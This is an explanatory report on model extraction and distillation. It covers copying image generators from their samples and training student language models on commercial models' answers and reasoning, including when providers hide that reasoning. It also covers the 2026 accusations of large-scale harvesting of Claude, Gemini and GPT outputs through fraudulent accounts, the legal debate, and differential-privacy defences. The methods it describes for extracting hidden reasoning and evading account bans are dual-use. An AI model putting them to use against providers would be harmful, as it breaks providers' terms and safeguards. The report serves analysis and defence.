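An attacker who only wants a model similar to the target can train one on the target's samples, without recovering the target's training data. For image generators, this works well until the target's own mistakes limit the copy. For language models, the result depends more on what the samples contain and how capable the attacker's model was beforehand.

### Copying an image generator

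Hu and Pang distinguish two goals. In accuracy extraction, the attacker wants a copy whose pictures have the same distribution as the target's. In fidelity extraction, the copy's pictures should have the same distribution as the target's training data. Suppose 10% of the faces in the training data wear glasses, but only 6% of the faces in the target's samples do. A perfect copy would generate glasses on 6% of its faces in accuracy extraction and on 10% in fidelity extraction.

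These names can be confusing because *Privacy Attacks and Protection in Generative Models* (Hu, 2023) reports the same experiments with the two terms swapped. Its usage is closer to what the terms mean for classifiers, where fidelity means giving the same answers as the target, including the wrong ones.

Either goal requires a measure of how far apart two sets of pictures are. Hu and Pang use the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers, and a program fits a bell-shaped distribution to the lists from each set. Then

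FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two averages, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are matrices that describe how the numbers vary together, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. With only one number per picture, this becomes (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. If one set has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has 3 and 3, the FID is 1 + 4 = 5. Identical sets score 0.

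Hu and Pang trained two GAN designs, PGGAN and SNGAN, on about 203,000 celebrity photographs and, separately, on 126,000 pictures of churches. The attack on each has three steps:

1. Collect samples, either by querying the target or by downloading a published set.
2. Train a new GAN on them as if they were real photographs.
3. Keep the version whose pictures have the lowest FID from the target's samples.

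The attacker doesn't need to know the target's design, or even which distribution its latent codes come from. Drawing the codes from the wrong distribution made almost no difference. The table shows the results for faces, with 50,000 samples.

| Target | Copy | FID, copy to target's samples | FID, copy to training photographs | FID, target to training photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | PGGAN | 1.02 | 4.93 | 3.40 |
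| PGGAN | SNGAN | 4.49 | 9.29 | 3.40 |
| SNGAN | PGGAN | 1.39 | 9.57 | 7.60 |
| SNGAN | SNGAN | 5.34 | 17.32 | 7.60 |

PGGAN, the stronger design, copied both targets almost perfectly. But its copy of SNGAN was much farther from the training photographs than its copy of another PGGAN, although both copies were trained on 50,000 samples. The difference must come mostly from the errors in SNGAN's samples, which the copy reproduced.

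The attack is cheap. Hu estimates that 10,000 queries would cost $13.50 and 90,000 would cost $133.50 at Google's price for analysing images.

### Why more samples stop helping

Extra samples can't correct the target's errors, so Hu and Pang also tried adding 10%, 20% or 30% of the real photographs to 50,000 samples. The table compares this with collecting more samples. It shows the FID from the training photographs for copies of PGGAN, which scored 3.40.

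| Pictures the copy trained on | PGGAN copy, samples only | PGGAN copy, some real photographs | SNGAN copy, samples only | SNGAN copy, some real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 4.93 | – | 9.29 | – |
| About 70,000 | 4.65 | 4.54 | 8.38 | 8.16 |
| About 90,000 | 4.44 | 4.15 | 7.38 | 7.02 |
| About 111,000 | – | 3.78 | – | 6.59 |

Hu and Pang conclude that extra samples soon bring little improvement. This fits the PGGAN copy, whose FID improved by 0.28 with the first 20,000 extra samples and by 0.21 with the next 20,000. The SNGAN copy was still improving steadily at 90,000, so a weaker copy may benefit from more samples before its improvement slows. Real photographs helped in every comparison, but with collections of equal size they lowered the FID by only 0.1 to 0.4, so part of the advantage of the best result, an FID of 3.78, comes from having more pictures.

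A toy example from Hu and Pang shows the limit more clearly. They trained a GAN on points that form 25 tight clusters and found that about 94% of its samples landed near a cluster, however many they collected. Collecting more samples therefore doesn't reduce the share of misplaced points, and nothing in the samples marks those points as mistakes.

Copies reproduce rare kinds of picture worst. Hu and Pang sorted pictures into 30 groups by appearance and found that the target tended to produce the common groups too often and the rare ones too seldom. The copies exaggerated both errors. By one measure of the difference in group proportions, PGGAN's copy was more than twice as far from the training data as PGGAN itself.

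The target's discriminator can help correct such errors, because it has learned to compare the samples with real data. For a given generator, the best possible discriminator gives a picture x the score

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x))

so D(x) / (1 − D(x)) equals p_real(x) / p_generated(x). A score of 0.8 means that such pictures are four times as common in the training data as among the samples, and a score of 0.2 means that they are four times as rare. The attacker can use the scores to keep more of the first kind and fewer of the second. In the toy example, this raised the share of well-placed points from 94.2% to 95.6%. On real pictures, combining the discriminator with some training data generally worked better than using the training data alone.

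Hu and Pang needed real training data to calibrate the discriminator's scores. An attacker who has only samples has neither that data nor the discriminator, so the copy will normally reproduce the target's errors.

An imperfect copy can still be useful. Hu and Pang used 50,000 samples to copy a StyleGAN trained on 3 million bedroom pictures. They then trained the copy further on 168,000 classroom pictures and reached an FID of 16.47, compared with 20.34 for the same design trained from scratch. With 50,000 kitchen pictures, the FID was 7.59, compared with 8.83. They didn't try starting from a free, published generator, so the attacker might have done as well without copying anything.

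Image-translation models, which turn one kind of picture into another, give the attacker matching pairs of inputs and outputs. *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal* (2021) copied models that turn selfies into anime portraits and Monet paintings into photographs. In a study with 125 participants, ratings of the copies' pictures and the targets' pictures were equivalent to within 0.3 standard deviations. This fits Hu and Pang's finding that copies match the target's output much better than they match the data the target was trained on.

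### Fitting a student to a teacher's answers

In distillation, the model that learns is the student, and the model that supplies the outputs is the teacher. An attacker with only samples has pairs of a prompt x and the teacher's answer y, and adjusts the student's parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the answer's token number t and the sum runs over every token of every answer. The loss is small if the student gives a high probability to each token that the teacher chose.

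A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can use all of them:

L(θ) = −Σ Σᵥ p_teacher(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) × log p_θ(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives "big" 70%, "large" 20% and "huge" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The full loss is 0.89. The attacker sees only one word, so the loss is 0.69 if the word is "big", 1.20 if it is "large" and 1.61 if it is "huge". These average 0.89 over many answers drawn at a temperature of 1. Answers therefore train the student in the same direction as the probabilities, but with more noise, so the attacker needs more of them.

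Developers can benefit from having only part of the list of probabilities. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested a method that uses the teacher's probabilities for its 16 most likely tokens at each position. Using only four lowered the student's scores on eight maths tests by an average of 1.23 percentage points. Plain text has the practical advantage of working even if the two models divide text into different tokens.

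### Copying style without ability

*DistillGuard* (2026), which evaluates altered outputs as a defence, cites Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM, all from 2023, as small open models that gained substantial abilities by training on commercial models' outputs. Vicuna's developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and many people concluded that companies with closed models would soon have no advantage.

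Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations and answers that other people had already put online. Crowd workers compared the copies' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal or better.

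Much of this success came from imitating ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time and the copy 81%. A second answer from ChatGPT was a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But in one example, the copy's confident, well-organised explanation of a machine-learning method was completely wrong. A rater who didn't know the subject could easily have missed this.

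Tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving showed little or no improvement. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues also trained copies on 6,000 short questions and answers of this type that ChatGPT had generated.

| LLaMA model | Before imitation | After general conversations | After 6,000 similar questions |
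|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on the targeted questions closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT, while training on the general conversations widened it. Answer format may explain some of this difference, because the test counts only exact matches and so favours a model that has learned to answer in a few words over one that has learned to chat.

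Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model acquires most of its knowledge in its original training, and that imitation mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge. Starting from a larger model helped much more than adding conversations. They tried only fairly simple ways of collecting answers and training on them, so other kinds of imitation might still transfer ability.

### Training on written reasoning

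Imitation became more promising when developers released models that show long reasoning before they answer. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) names Gemini, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 as models whose visible reasoning could be used to train small models. A small model can learn almost nothing about how to solve a problem from an answer such as "204", but several pages of working contain methods it can use on other problems.

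Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The Qwen model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, rose from 26.7% to 50%, compared with 60% for the Google model. A grading program judged only 54% of the training answers correct, so the Qwen model apparently learned a way of working more than it learned facts. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model could already reason and that the examples merely activated the ability.

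The choice of examples mattered a lot. Training on a thousand picked at random from the same pool gave only 36.7%, while training on the whole pool of 59,000 gave 53.3%, barely better than the chosen thousand. That last comparison is very imprecise because the test had only 30 problems, and the true difference could be anywhere from 13 points in favour of the chosen thousand to 20 points in favour of the pool. Another model of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, scored 72.6%, but its teacher was also better, so the number of examples may not explain the whole gap.

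Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments with a 7-billion-parameter student, normally using 31,600 examples. Average scores rose clearly as they increased the number of examples from 316 to 31,600. They also found that:

- Questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3 when they tested sources of coding questions, compared with 36.4 for questions from 16 sources.
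- Collecting 16 answers to each question worked about as well as collecting single answers to more questions, so an attacker can enlarge a dataset without finding new questions.
- Removing answers that seemed wrong didn't help enough to justify having fewer examples.
- QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on several of the tests.

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) also found that stronger teachers don't reliably produce better students. A student with 3 billion parameters often improved little when trained on reasoning from R1, perhaps because the reasoning was too unfamiliar or difficult to learn from. An attacker may therefore gain less from the best commercial model than from a weaker one that suits the student.

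None of these experiments shows how much of the improvement comes from the reasoning itself. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) isolated its effect by having one teacher answer the same prompts twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. They trained students of five sizes on each set of answers, using either 1.3 million general examples or 300,000 maths examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

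| Student's parameters | Open maths questions: answers only | With reasoning | General multiple choice: answers only | With reasoning | General open questions after maths-only training: answers only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 | 31.8 | 8.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 | 50.8 | 38.3 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 | 59.8 | 48.6 |
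| 7 billion | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 | 66.5 | 60.4 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 | 70.8 | 69.2 |

The first four columns of scores come from students trained on the general examples. Training on reasoning raised the maths scores of all but the smallest student by 15 to 21 points, and the 3-billion-parameter student trained with reasoning beat the 14-billion-parameter student trained without it. Even the largest student was well behind the teacher, which scored 92.1% on the same questions.

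Reasoning takes a lot of compute because it is 5 to 20 times as long as an ordinary answer. With the same compute, training a larger student on answers alone usually worked at least as well as training a smaller one with reasoning. Boizard and colleagues also found that students got most of the benefit of reasoning when only 25% to 50% of their examples included it, so an attacker doesn't need the reasoning behind every answer.

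### When the provider hides the reasoning

Many providers now return only an answer and perhaps a short summary of the reasoning. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested how much protection this gives, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher and two small open models as students. Training directly on its answers made both students worse at maths. When they trained instead on artificial reasoning that another model had written to fit the answers and summaries, the scores rose:

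| Student and test | Before training | Answers only | Artificial reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, competition maths | 71.2% | 68.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science and maths problems | 28.3% | 27.6% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, competition maths | 42.1% | 13.0% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, coding | 28.9% | 0.8% | 28.9% |

It is less clear how much of this ability came from GPT-5.4 mini, because students trained on DeepSeek-R1's openly available reasoning did about as well, or better in Llama's case. When Zhang and colleagues used a much weaker open model than R1 to help produce the artificial reasoning, the Qwen student still scored 31.6% on the science and maths problems, compared with 19.7% after training on the weak model's own reasoning. The commercial answers were therefore useful for training, even though hiding the reasoning makes simple imitation much less effective.

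### What a copy lacks

The copy does not have the target's parameters. Outputs can't determine them uniquely, because rearranging a neural network's units changes the order of its parameters but not its outputs. The student also often has a different design and size. Boizard and colleagues' largest student had about one-seventeenth as many parameters as its teacher. Attacks that need the target's own parameters, such as the strongest membership attacks on image generators, therefore can't simply use the copy's.

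The copy also only approximates the original model's behaviour. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) calls a student indistinguishable from its teacher if no tester with limited queries and computing power can tell their outputs apart with an advantage above ε on a given range of prompts. Distillation brought Qwen and Llama students closer to their teachers and made them harder to tell apart, but trained classifiers could still distinguish them.

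A copy acquires only some of the original model's safeguards. Gudibande and colleagues found that their copies produced less toxic text as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because the copies learned to decline in a similar way. But the researchers measured toxicity on a standard set of prompts, which doesn't show whether a copy would refuse a dangerous request from someone determined to get an answer. A copy can learn refusals only if the attacker leaves them in the training data. It doesn't acquire the separate filters that a provider uses to screen requests and answers, because they aren't part of the model it imitates.

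Abilities outside the range of the queries mostly don't transfer either. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) increased the number of chemistry examples from 50,000 to 360,000. The student's score on the tasks it trained on rose from 19.3 to 32.5, but its scores on related tasks hardly changed, and those on unrelated tasks fell slightly. In Boizard and colleagues' experiment, small students trained on maths reasoning did much worse on general open-ended questions than those trained on maths answers.

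Larger students are a partial exception. After the same maths-only training, including reasoning in the training data instead of answers alone raised scores on general multiple-choice questions by 6.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter student and 8.7 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. A habit of working through problems step by step could explain the gain, since the students can't have learned facts that the teacher never mentioned.

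## Copying commercial language models at scale

In controlled experiments, researchers rarely train a student model on more than about a million of a teacher model's answers. In 2026, American AI companies accused Chinese rivals of collecting far more answers from commercial models. There is good evidence that the collecting took place, but outsiders can't measure how much it improved the rivals' models.

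### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts. The prompts covered many kinds of task, and Google concluded that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google did not say who was responsible, but it attributed such attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world.

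Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a prompt and a response, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

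The US government then took up the accusations. In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in their joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

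Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, gives much larger counts than the February announcement. The daily averages in the table assume that the activity lasted throughout each period.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
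| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total looks small beside Alibaba's partly because it covers only two weeks. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have matched its February count in just over four hours. Some of that growth may come from better detection, and some from DeepSeek forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account.

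On 30 September, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of only four per user. The number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the campaign down. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but wasn't sure that all the activity was connected.

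### What the developers collected

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to use the methods that succeeded. Another company's model can help with both stages.

| Material | Use in training | Example reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Examples for the student to imitate | Alibaba turned Claude's responses into training examples for three versions of Qwen |
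| Graded judgements | Scores for the student's own attempts | DeepSeek had Claude grade work against a list of criteria |
| Tool-using sessions | Examples of long jobs, with the commands and their results | MiniMax and Moonshot targeted coding and the use of tools |
| Tasks | Problems for the student to practise on | Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests |
| Cleaned data | Fewer errors in existing examples | Zhipu had Claude tidy up material it had already collected |

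Judgements are most valuable when an answer is hard to check. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that it takes a capable model to judge whether someone has converted a whole codebase to another programming language without breaking any feature, but not to check that 1 + 2 = 3. A grader is even more useful if it explains its scores. According to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, the explanation shows how the model recognises errors and weighs them against each other.

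A developer can collect training answers from one model and use another to grade them. According to Anthropic, before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu collected solutions to hacking exercises from another American company's model and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them.

Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct the software environments its customers had been working in, presumably so that it could train its own models in them. DeepSeek asked Claude for harmless-sounding replacements for politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to teach its models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Several of the campaigns also tried to obtain the hidden reasoning of the models they were copying.

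A single training example can take several exchanges with a model. Over ten days in June, Zhipu sent Claude more than 3 million requests, most of them to clean material it had already collected. If a developer collects one answer, has it cleaned three times and then has it graded, it has used five exchanges to make one example.

### How the providers identified the companies

For the February cases, Anthropic cites IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and reports from other companies that saw the same behaviour. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronised patterns, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers through request metadata. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the activity with the company's published product plans.

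These would be good reasons to name a company if the records are as Anthropic describes them. The product plans are the main item outsiders can look up, and a match in timing would be weak evidence on its own. The wording of the prompts is also often inconclusive. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that every collection method it lists also has innocent uses.

In a September publication, Anthropic again expressed "high confidence" but listed no technical indicators for the distillation cases. It did list web domains and an IP address for an unrelated network of fake dating apps.

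The number of requests attributed to each company is less certain than the companies' identities. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic moved to a second group, and some accounts in that group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In the February cases, one reseller network mixed copying with ordinary customers' requests across more than 20,000 accounts. Anthropic doesn't explain how it divided such traffic, so a company's total could include other people's requests or omit some of its own.

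OpenAI published no technical evidence for its claim about Moonshot and told CyberScoop it was withholding details for security reasons, according to Johnson. OpenAI had earlier given a House of Representatives committee some information about DeepSeek. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that this included a claim that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. Similar accusations from two providers are stronger evidence than an accusation from one, although both providers compete with the companies they accuse.

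Some dates in the advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI conflict with public release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. They also date R1 to early 2025. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so neither could have helped train the original R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 that DeepSeek released later that year.

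The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download under a permissive licence. Training on such a model's outputs is authorised under the Frontier Model Forum's definition. These problems make the advisory less reliable on which model helped train which, but they don't refute the general accusation.

### Moonshot's reply about Kimi K3

The agencies also claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Shen reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, had already mocked the White House's version of this claim in July, writing that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July.

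Xian's argument is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic was already apologising for Fable 5's safeguards in June, so some users had apparently tried the model before July. A developer can also add new examples near the end of training without restarting it.

Even so, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who works on the open Olmo models, thinks the timing makes an effect unlikely. He explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that fine-tuning on another model's answers is only the start of a long process of filtering, further training and reinforcement learning. Anthropic itself describes only Zhipu as trying to copy Fable, and says the requests Moonshot forwarded went mostly to Claude Opus. The claim that Moonshot collected Opus's answers for training therefore has much better support than the claim about Fable 5.

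Huang Zhenxin, head of Moonshot's enterprise business, denied on 21 July that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models. According to 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, he credited its performance to original design, including a training method that he said gets 40 trillion tokens' worth of learning from 20 trillion. His explanation could be true even if Moonshot had also trained K3 on Claude's answers. The same article reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, accepted that distillation couldn't account for K3's performance, although he criticised the release on other grounds.

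China also rejected the American claims and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). All these replies came in July, before Anthropic accused Moonshot of passing off Claude's answers as Kimi's.

### How much copying contributes

The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Anthropic makes the more moderate claim that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic has a political interest in the issue as well as a commercial one. It supports limits on chip exports to China, and argues that people wrongly take Chinese progress as a sign that the limits have failed.

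CNAS argues that firms in such a competitive market wouldn't invest so much in copying unless it benefited them. It also cites a Chinese researcher's warning about his country's "reliance on shortcuts". CNAS adds that China has relatively few firms selling expert-written training data, so developers may be getting training data from American models instead.

The companies' effort shows that they expect a benefit, but not that the benefit is large. Some relays sell access for a few percent of the list price, so even a modest improvement could justify the expense. The investor Kevin Xu also doubts the point about training data. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, he argues that Chinese suppliers would meet the demand if it arose, and that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, mostly for independent labs. But Anthropic's largest count is for Alibaba,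 one of China's biggest technology companies, so independent labs are not the only heavy users.

Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thinks copying clearly helps but is probably not the main cause of Chinese progress. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that copying supplies only part of what a developer needs, chiefly training data, and can't be used to steal a whole model. She considers several other factors at least as important, and calls Chinese scientists and engineers "genuinely innovative". She testified in April, before the largest counts became public.

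Lambert's objection is more technical. In reinforcement learning, the student model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers can't replace them. Generating these attempts takes most of the computing power. As developers get more of a model's final performance from reinforcement learning, copied answers matter less. Lambert thinks copying now helps most when a developer starts work in a new area, such as a physics test on which American models are far ahead.

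This argument applies better to copied answers than to graded judgements, which developers can use during reinforcement learning itself. Lambert replies that such grading is unreliable and that the best models cost too much to use for it. Cheap access through relays weakens his point about cost. He also notes that DeepSeek made very few grading requests, but he was referring to the February figures.

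Copying can help even a developer that could make equally good data itself, because the provider's chips generate the answers and the developer's own chips are left free for other work. CNAS and Lambert agree that this matters in China, where export controls have made chips scarce.

Measuring copying's contribution directly would require training the same model twice, once with the copied data and once without. CNAS explains that outsiders have neither the original models nor the data, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores can't replace this experiment, because they can have more than one explanation. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science than on abstract puzzles, which could result from copying or from concentrating on useful skills.

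Some Chinese models also call themselves Claude. Lambert attributes this to fine-tuning on text from Claude, which would usually have to include Claude's reasoning. The models' use of the name is evidence that their developers used some of Claude's output, but it doesn't show how much the output helped.

### The counts beside controlled studies

In February, Lambert estimated in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens. Lambert concluded that the copied material could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but he didn't consider it crucial.

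CNAS uses Lambert's estimate to argue that each company's share would exceed the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-R1 "by orders of magnitude". The research group Epoch AI puts that data at 6.4 billion tokens. Dividing Lambert's estimate equally among three companies gives 50 to 133 billion tokens each, or about 8 to 21 times as much. But the actual shares were very unequal. Assuming the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data.

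The same calculation gives 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens for Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. That estimate is very rough because nobody outside Anthropic knows how long the exchanges were or how many went into training.

The next table compares the numbers of exchanges with the numbers of examples that researchers used to train students.

| Student or campaign | Examples or exchanges |
|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues' Qwen student | 1,000 |
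| Guha and colleagues' usual training set | 31,600 |
| DeepSeek, February count | 150,000 |
| Qwen student trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 800,000 |
| Boizard and colleagues' general training set | 1.3 million |
| Moonshot, February count | 3.4 million |
| MiniMax, February count | 13 million |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million |

Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, although the Qwen student became much better at competition maths after only 1,000 examples. The same examples could help that student a lot but barely improve DeepSeek's model, because the student had little training in long reasoning, whereas DeepSeek had already built a strong reasoning model.

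The benefit also doesn't grow in proportion to the amount of material, since the same student model did barely better with 59,000 examples. The larger campaigns collected more than enough material to meaningfully improve the skills they targeted, but the amount they collected doesn't show how large the improvement was.

In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation could bring significant improvement with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it published no figures. OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) later described one of the company's tests, in which student models trained on a model's exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security than those trained on summaries. This result supports the decision to hide the reasoning, but it doesn't measure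 how much copying contributed to any Chinese model.

### Contract, law and ordinary practice

Training a competing model on a provider's outputs usually breaches the provider's terms of use, which Toner describes as a contractual violation. It is less clear whether it also breaks the law. The Google Threat Intelligence Group calls it intellectual property theft and warns of legal action, while AI experts quoted by Shen reply that a model's output isn't protected by copyright. Toner thinks copying could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data, but she leaves the question open.

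A contract generally binds only the parties who agreed to it. A provider therefore has a stronger contract claim against a company that opened the accounts than against one that bought saved conversations from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. Using stolen payment cards or account keys is illegal regardless of how the answers are used.

On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish foreign companies that copy American models without permission, according to CNAS. The next day, the White House promised in a memorandum to help American developers and impose consequences on the companies responsible.

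Lambert's *The distillation panic*, published on Interconnects, presents distillation, or training on other models' outputs, as ordinary practice. He writes that his team trained its Olmo models on outputs from a mixture of open and closed models, and that Nvidia trained its Nemotron models largely on outputs from Chinese ones. When asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Elon Musk answered "Partly." Lambert knows of only one prominent case before the recent Chinese ones in which a provider restricted a company's accounts for distillation.

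Lambert wants providers to stop people from using false identities or extracting hidden reasoning, but he would call those practices "jailbreaking or abuse" and reserve "distillation" for the training method. The distinction is useful, but providers could still object when someone obtains answers honestly and then breaches the terms by training a competitor on them. Lambert also worries that vague rules would discourage American academics and small companies from using Chinese open models, for which he sees no immediate substitute.

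Any law would also have to define how direct the copying must be. Lambert gives the example of a developer who uses GPT to create training data for a small model that converts PDFs into clean text, then trains a new language model on the converted documents. GPT helped to produce the new model's training data, but that data may not contain any of GPT's answers.

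## What providers can do about it

Lawsuits and terms of use mostly help a provider after someone has copied its model. Before that, the provider can limit what the model's samples reveal about the training data and make it harder to collect enough samples to train a copy. These goals need separate defences, because a model that reveals nothing about any one person may still be worth copying.

### Differential privacy

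Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change what a model does. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The smaller ε is, the less one record can affect the model. The second number, δ, allows a small exception to this limit, and developers usually set it far below one divided by the number of records.

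Most developers who want this guarantee for a neural network change how each training step works:

1. Compute the adjustment that each example in the batch would make to the parameters.
2. Shrink any adjustment that exceeds a fixed limit.
3. Add up the adjustments, then add random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. Update the parameters with the result.

No example can push the parameters further than the limit, and the noise hides whether any one example was in the batch.

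The protection covers any number of samples, because each one is computed from the finished model, a prompt and some random numbers, without using the training data again. The same ε and δ hold even if an attacker has a billion samples or the model's parameters. If a provider instead kept an unprotected model and added noise to each answer, the privacy loss could grow with every answer. By the simplest accounting, a thousand answers at ε = 0.01 each could add up to ε = 10. Training a second model on the same records also adds to the total privacy loss.

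The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be the set of models that would make the attacker call a certain record a member. If the record was in the training data, the probability of S is the true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability of S is the false-positive rate. Therefore

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, the attack can find at most about 0.27% of the members (2.718 × 0.1%), compared with 0.1% by guessing. In the earlier example of a hospital with 1,000 patients in a city of a million, the attacker would wrongly flag about 1,000 people and find, on average, fewer than three patients. The limit holds even if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset.

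| ε | Most members an attack can find at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
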